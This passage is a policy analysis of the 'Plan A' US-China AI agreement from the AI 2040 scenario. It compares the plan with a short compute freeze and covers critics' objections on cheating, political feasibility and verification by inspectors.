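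The plan begins with the two countries declaring their computing power and temporarily stopping new training runs, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. After long negotiations, training resumes under joint supervision. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace an estimated 98.5% of existing ones, and move them to data centres that both can audit. They would then raise a common ceiling on capability until AI matches the best human experts in the mid-2030s, and pause there while AI systems help to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

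Companies would have to publish their training methods, which would deliberately shrink the American lead. To discourage cheating, new American data centres would go in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and new Chinese ones in Canada, within easy reach of the United States. American chips would also need regular encrypted permission from China to keep running, and Chinese chips would need the same from the United States.

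| | Freeze designed for outside observation | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 to 19 months at first | About a decade |
| Computing power | As little growth as possible | Roughly 10,000-fold growth by 2040 |
| Permitted capability | Stays where it is | Rises in steps, with a long pause in the 2030s |
| Gap between the countries | Stays much the same | Largely closes |
| Protection against cheating | Too little time to profit from it | Inspection, and the threat of destroying data centres |

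An agreement can last for years and let computing power grow if it has good inspectors, but both would be dangerous without them. Plan A accepts that some cheating would go undetected, and calculates that a project using the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

Davidson doubts that the threat of destruction would deter cheating. Detection might take days, and by then a cheat with vast computing power could already be far ahead. The victim might also decide not to retaliate, because destroying the cheat's data centres would mean losing its own. He also worries that if the deal collapsed, China would have nearly caught up in computing power and would know all the leading algorithms.

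The political objections are at least as serious. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the terms most likely to attract Beijing are the ones Washington is most likely to reject, while a deal that preserved a large American lead would look to Beijing like containment. *AI 2040* itself estimates a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Its authors give Plan A, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening, according to Kokotajlo's interviewers.

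Another critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, points out that the plan has no procedure for settling the governments' disagreements about what to ban. In the scenario, the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until one gives way. The essay also doubts that China expects to fall far enough behind to want such an invasive deal. One of the plan's authors conceded that this would weaken China's motive, but replied that the United States would have more reason to sign if it were losing its lead.

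### Could a weak freeze lead to a strong one?

Plan A starts with something close to a weak freeze. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes a crude, hurried stopgap deal that gradually becomes a mature system. The forecaster Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thinks badly executed versions of the plan "can bootstrap into better ones". Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, similarly finds that near-term research and policy could make later verification cheaper and reduce the security worries that hinder it.

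Astral Codex Ten reports that the monitoring equipment for Plan A would take one or two years to develop, so a freeze of 12 to 19 months would provide much of the time needed. But Friedman says the project's own assessment found important parts of this work behind schedule or not yet started. If the equipment was late, the two governments would have to renew the freeze as the response window was getting shorter.

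Human inspectors could fill that gap. An article in AI Frontiers proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading labs and be allowed to read code, messages and records of computer use, which needs no new technology. The article plays down the risk of espionage because governments can already steal AI companies' secrets fairly easily. That is weak reassurance for a freeze meant to preserve the gap between the two countries. Washington might more easily accept inspectors from a neutral country, or a rule limiting inspectors to yes-or-no answers to a short list of questions.

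Inspections followed SALT I about 15 years later, but the Biological Weapons Convention has gone more than half a century without them. A weak AI freeze could also stay unverified if both governments claimed the political credit for it and lost interest in the harder work of verification. A fixed end date would help by forcing them to decide whether to strengthen the agreement, renew it unchanged or let it expire.

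A freeze could also discredit a stronger agreement, especially if it included promises that nobody could check. Suppose Washington accused Beijing of secretly improving its algorithms. Beijing could not prove its innocence, Washington would struggle to prove a violation, and American opponents of arms control would cite the dispute against later proposals. A quarrel over an undeclared data centre would be easier to settle, because both sides could point to a building. If the two governments want a weak freeze to lead to a verified one, their binding commitments should cover only very large training runs and new data centres, and they should treat any pledge about research as a statement of intent.
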